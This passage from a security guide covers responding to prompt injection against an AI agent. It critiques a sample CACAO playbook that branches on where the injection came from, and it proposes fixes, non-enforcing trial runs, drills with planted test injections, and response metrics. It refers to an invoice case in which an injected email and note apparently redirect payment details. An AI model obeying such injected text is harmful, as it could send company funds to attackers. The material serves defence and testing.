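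People can follow a playbook by hand, or software can run it. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks v2.0* (2023) defines a common playbook format so that different security products can run the same playbook. Steps can carry out commands, start another playbook, repeat, or choose a branch by testing a condition. A "parallel" step runs several branches at once and continues when all have finished. The format also has fields for delays and time limits. Documentation from the vendor S4E represents an approval in this format as a manual action assigned to a person.

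The coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration, then asks whether an injection is present. If not, it ends. If so, the response depends on where the injection was:

- For an injection in user input, the software suspends the session and asks a person to review it.
- For one in retrieved web content, it filters or re-ranks the documents.
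- For one in the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline.

All three branches then alert the security team and log the incident.

Choosing a response by the source of the injection is useful, but the playbook would handle the invoice case badly. It has no branch for an uncertain answer, although most of the company's alerts are uncertain. It would probably treat an email as retrieved content, so the software would filter the email without holding the change of bank details or looking for the note. The playbook also never saves a copy of the evidence, despite the same framework's advice to do so before containment. And it uses a "decision" step, which isn't in the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the format strictly might not run it.

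The company could fix this by adding a condition that separates weak alerts from strong ones, and a parallel step that withholds the email and copies the container once the agent has paused. The copy needs a time limit, because a stalled copy would otherwise keep the playbook from reaching the step that revokes the credential.

### Testing the policy

The safest first test is to run the policy without enforcing it. The software records what it would have held, paused or revoked, and people investigate a sample of those cases. Obsidian Security recommends starting new rules with alerts or approvals, and automating the response only after the results justify it.

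If the agent reads one text at each step, a month without enforcement would produce about 820 false alerts but only eight injections. The false alerts are plenty for estimating lost work, but eight injections are too few to estimate how many attacks the policy would stop. The month also can't show how an agent reacts to a refused action, because the software doesn't refuse any.

Drills can fill these gaps. The company plants a harmless test injection in a copy of the system with a simulated bank, then lets the policy run. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, along with practical drills in which teams test containment and measure response times. Some drills should start at night, and some should involve a genuine supplier letter, so that staff also practise clearing a false alarm. If 20 drills all go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

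Four measurements matter most:

- **Harm prevented** is the difference in simulated losses between drills with the policy on and the same drills with it off.
- **Work lost** includes delayed invoices, repeated steps and staff hours. Counting how often people reverse a response helps, but it misses the false stops that nobody challenged.
- **Time to containment** runs from the first harmful step until the last harmful effect stops. Time to acknowledgement is a poor substitute, as OpenAI's September case showed.
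- **Evidence retained** is best tested by giving the saved files to someone who didn't take part, and asking them to identify the email, the note and the message that left the company.

The company should repeat the drills whenever it changes the model, the agent's tools or its permissions. For example, after connecting the agent to the payment system, the company might no longer be able to undo an action that it could undo before.
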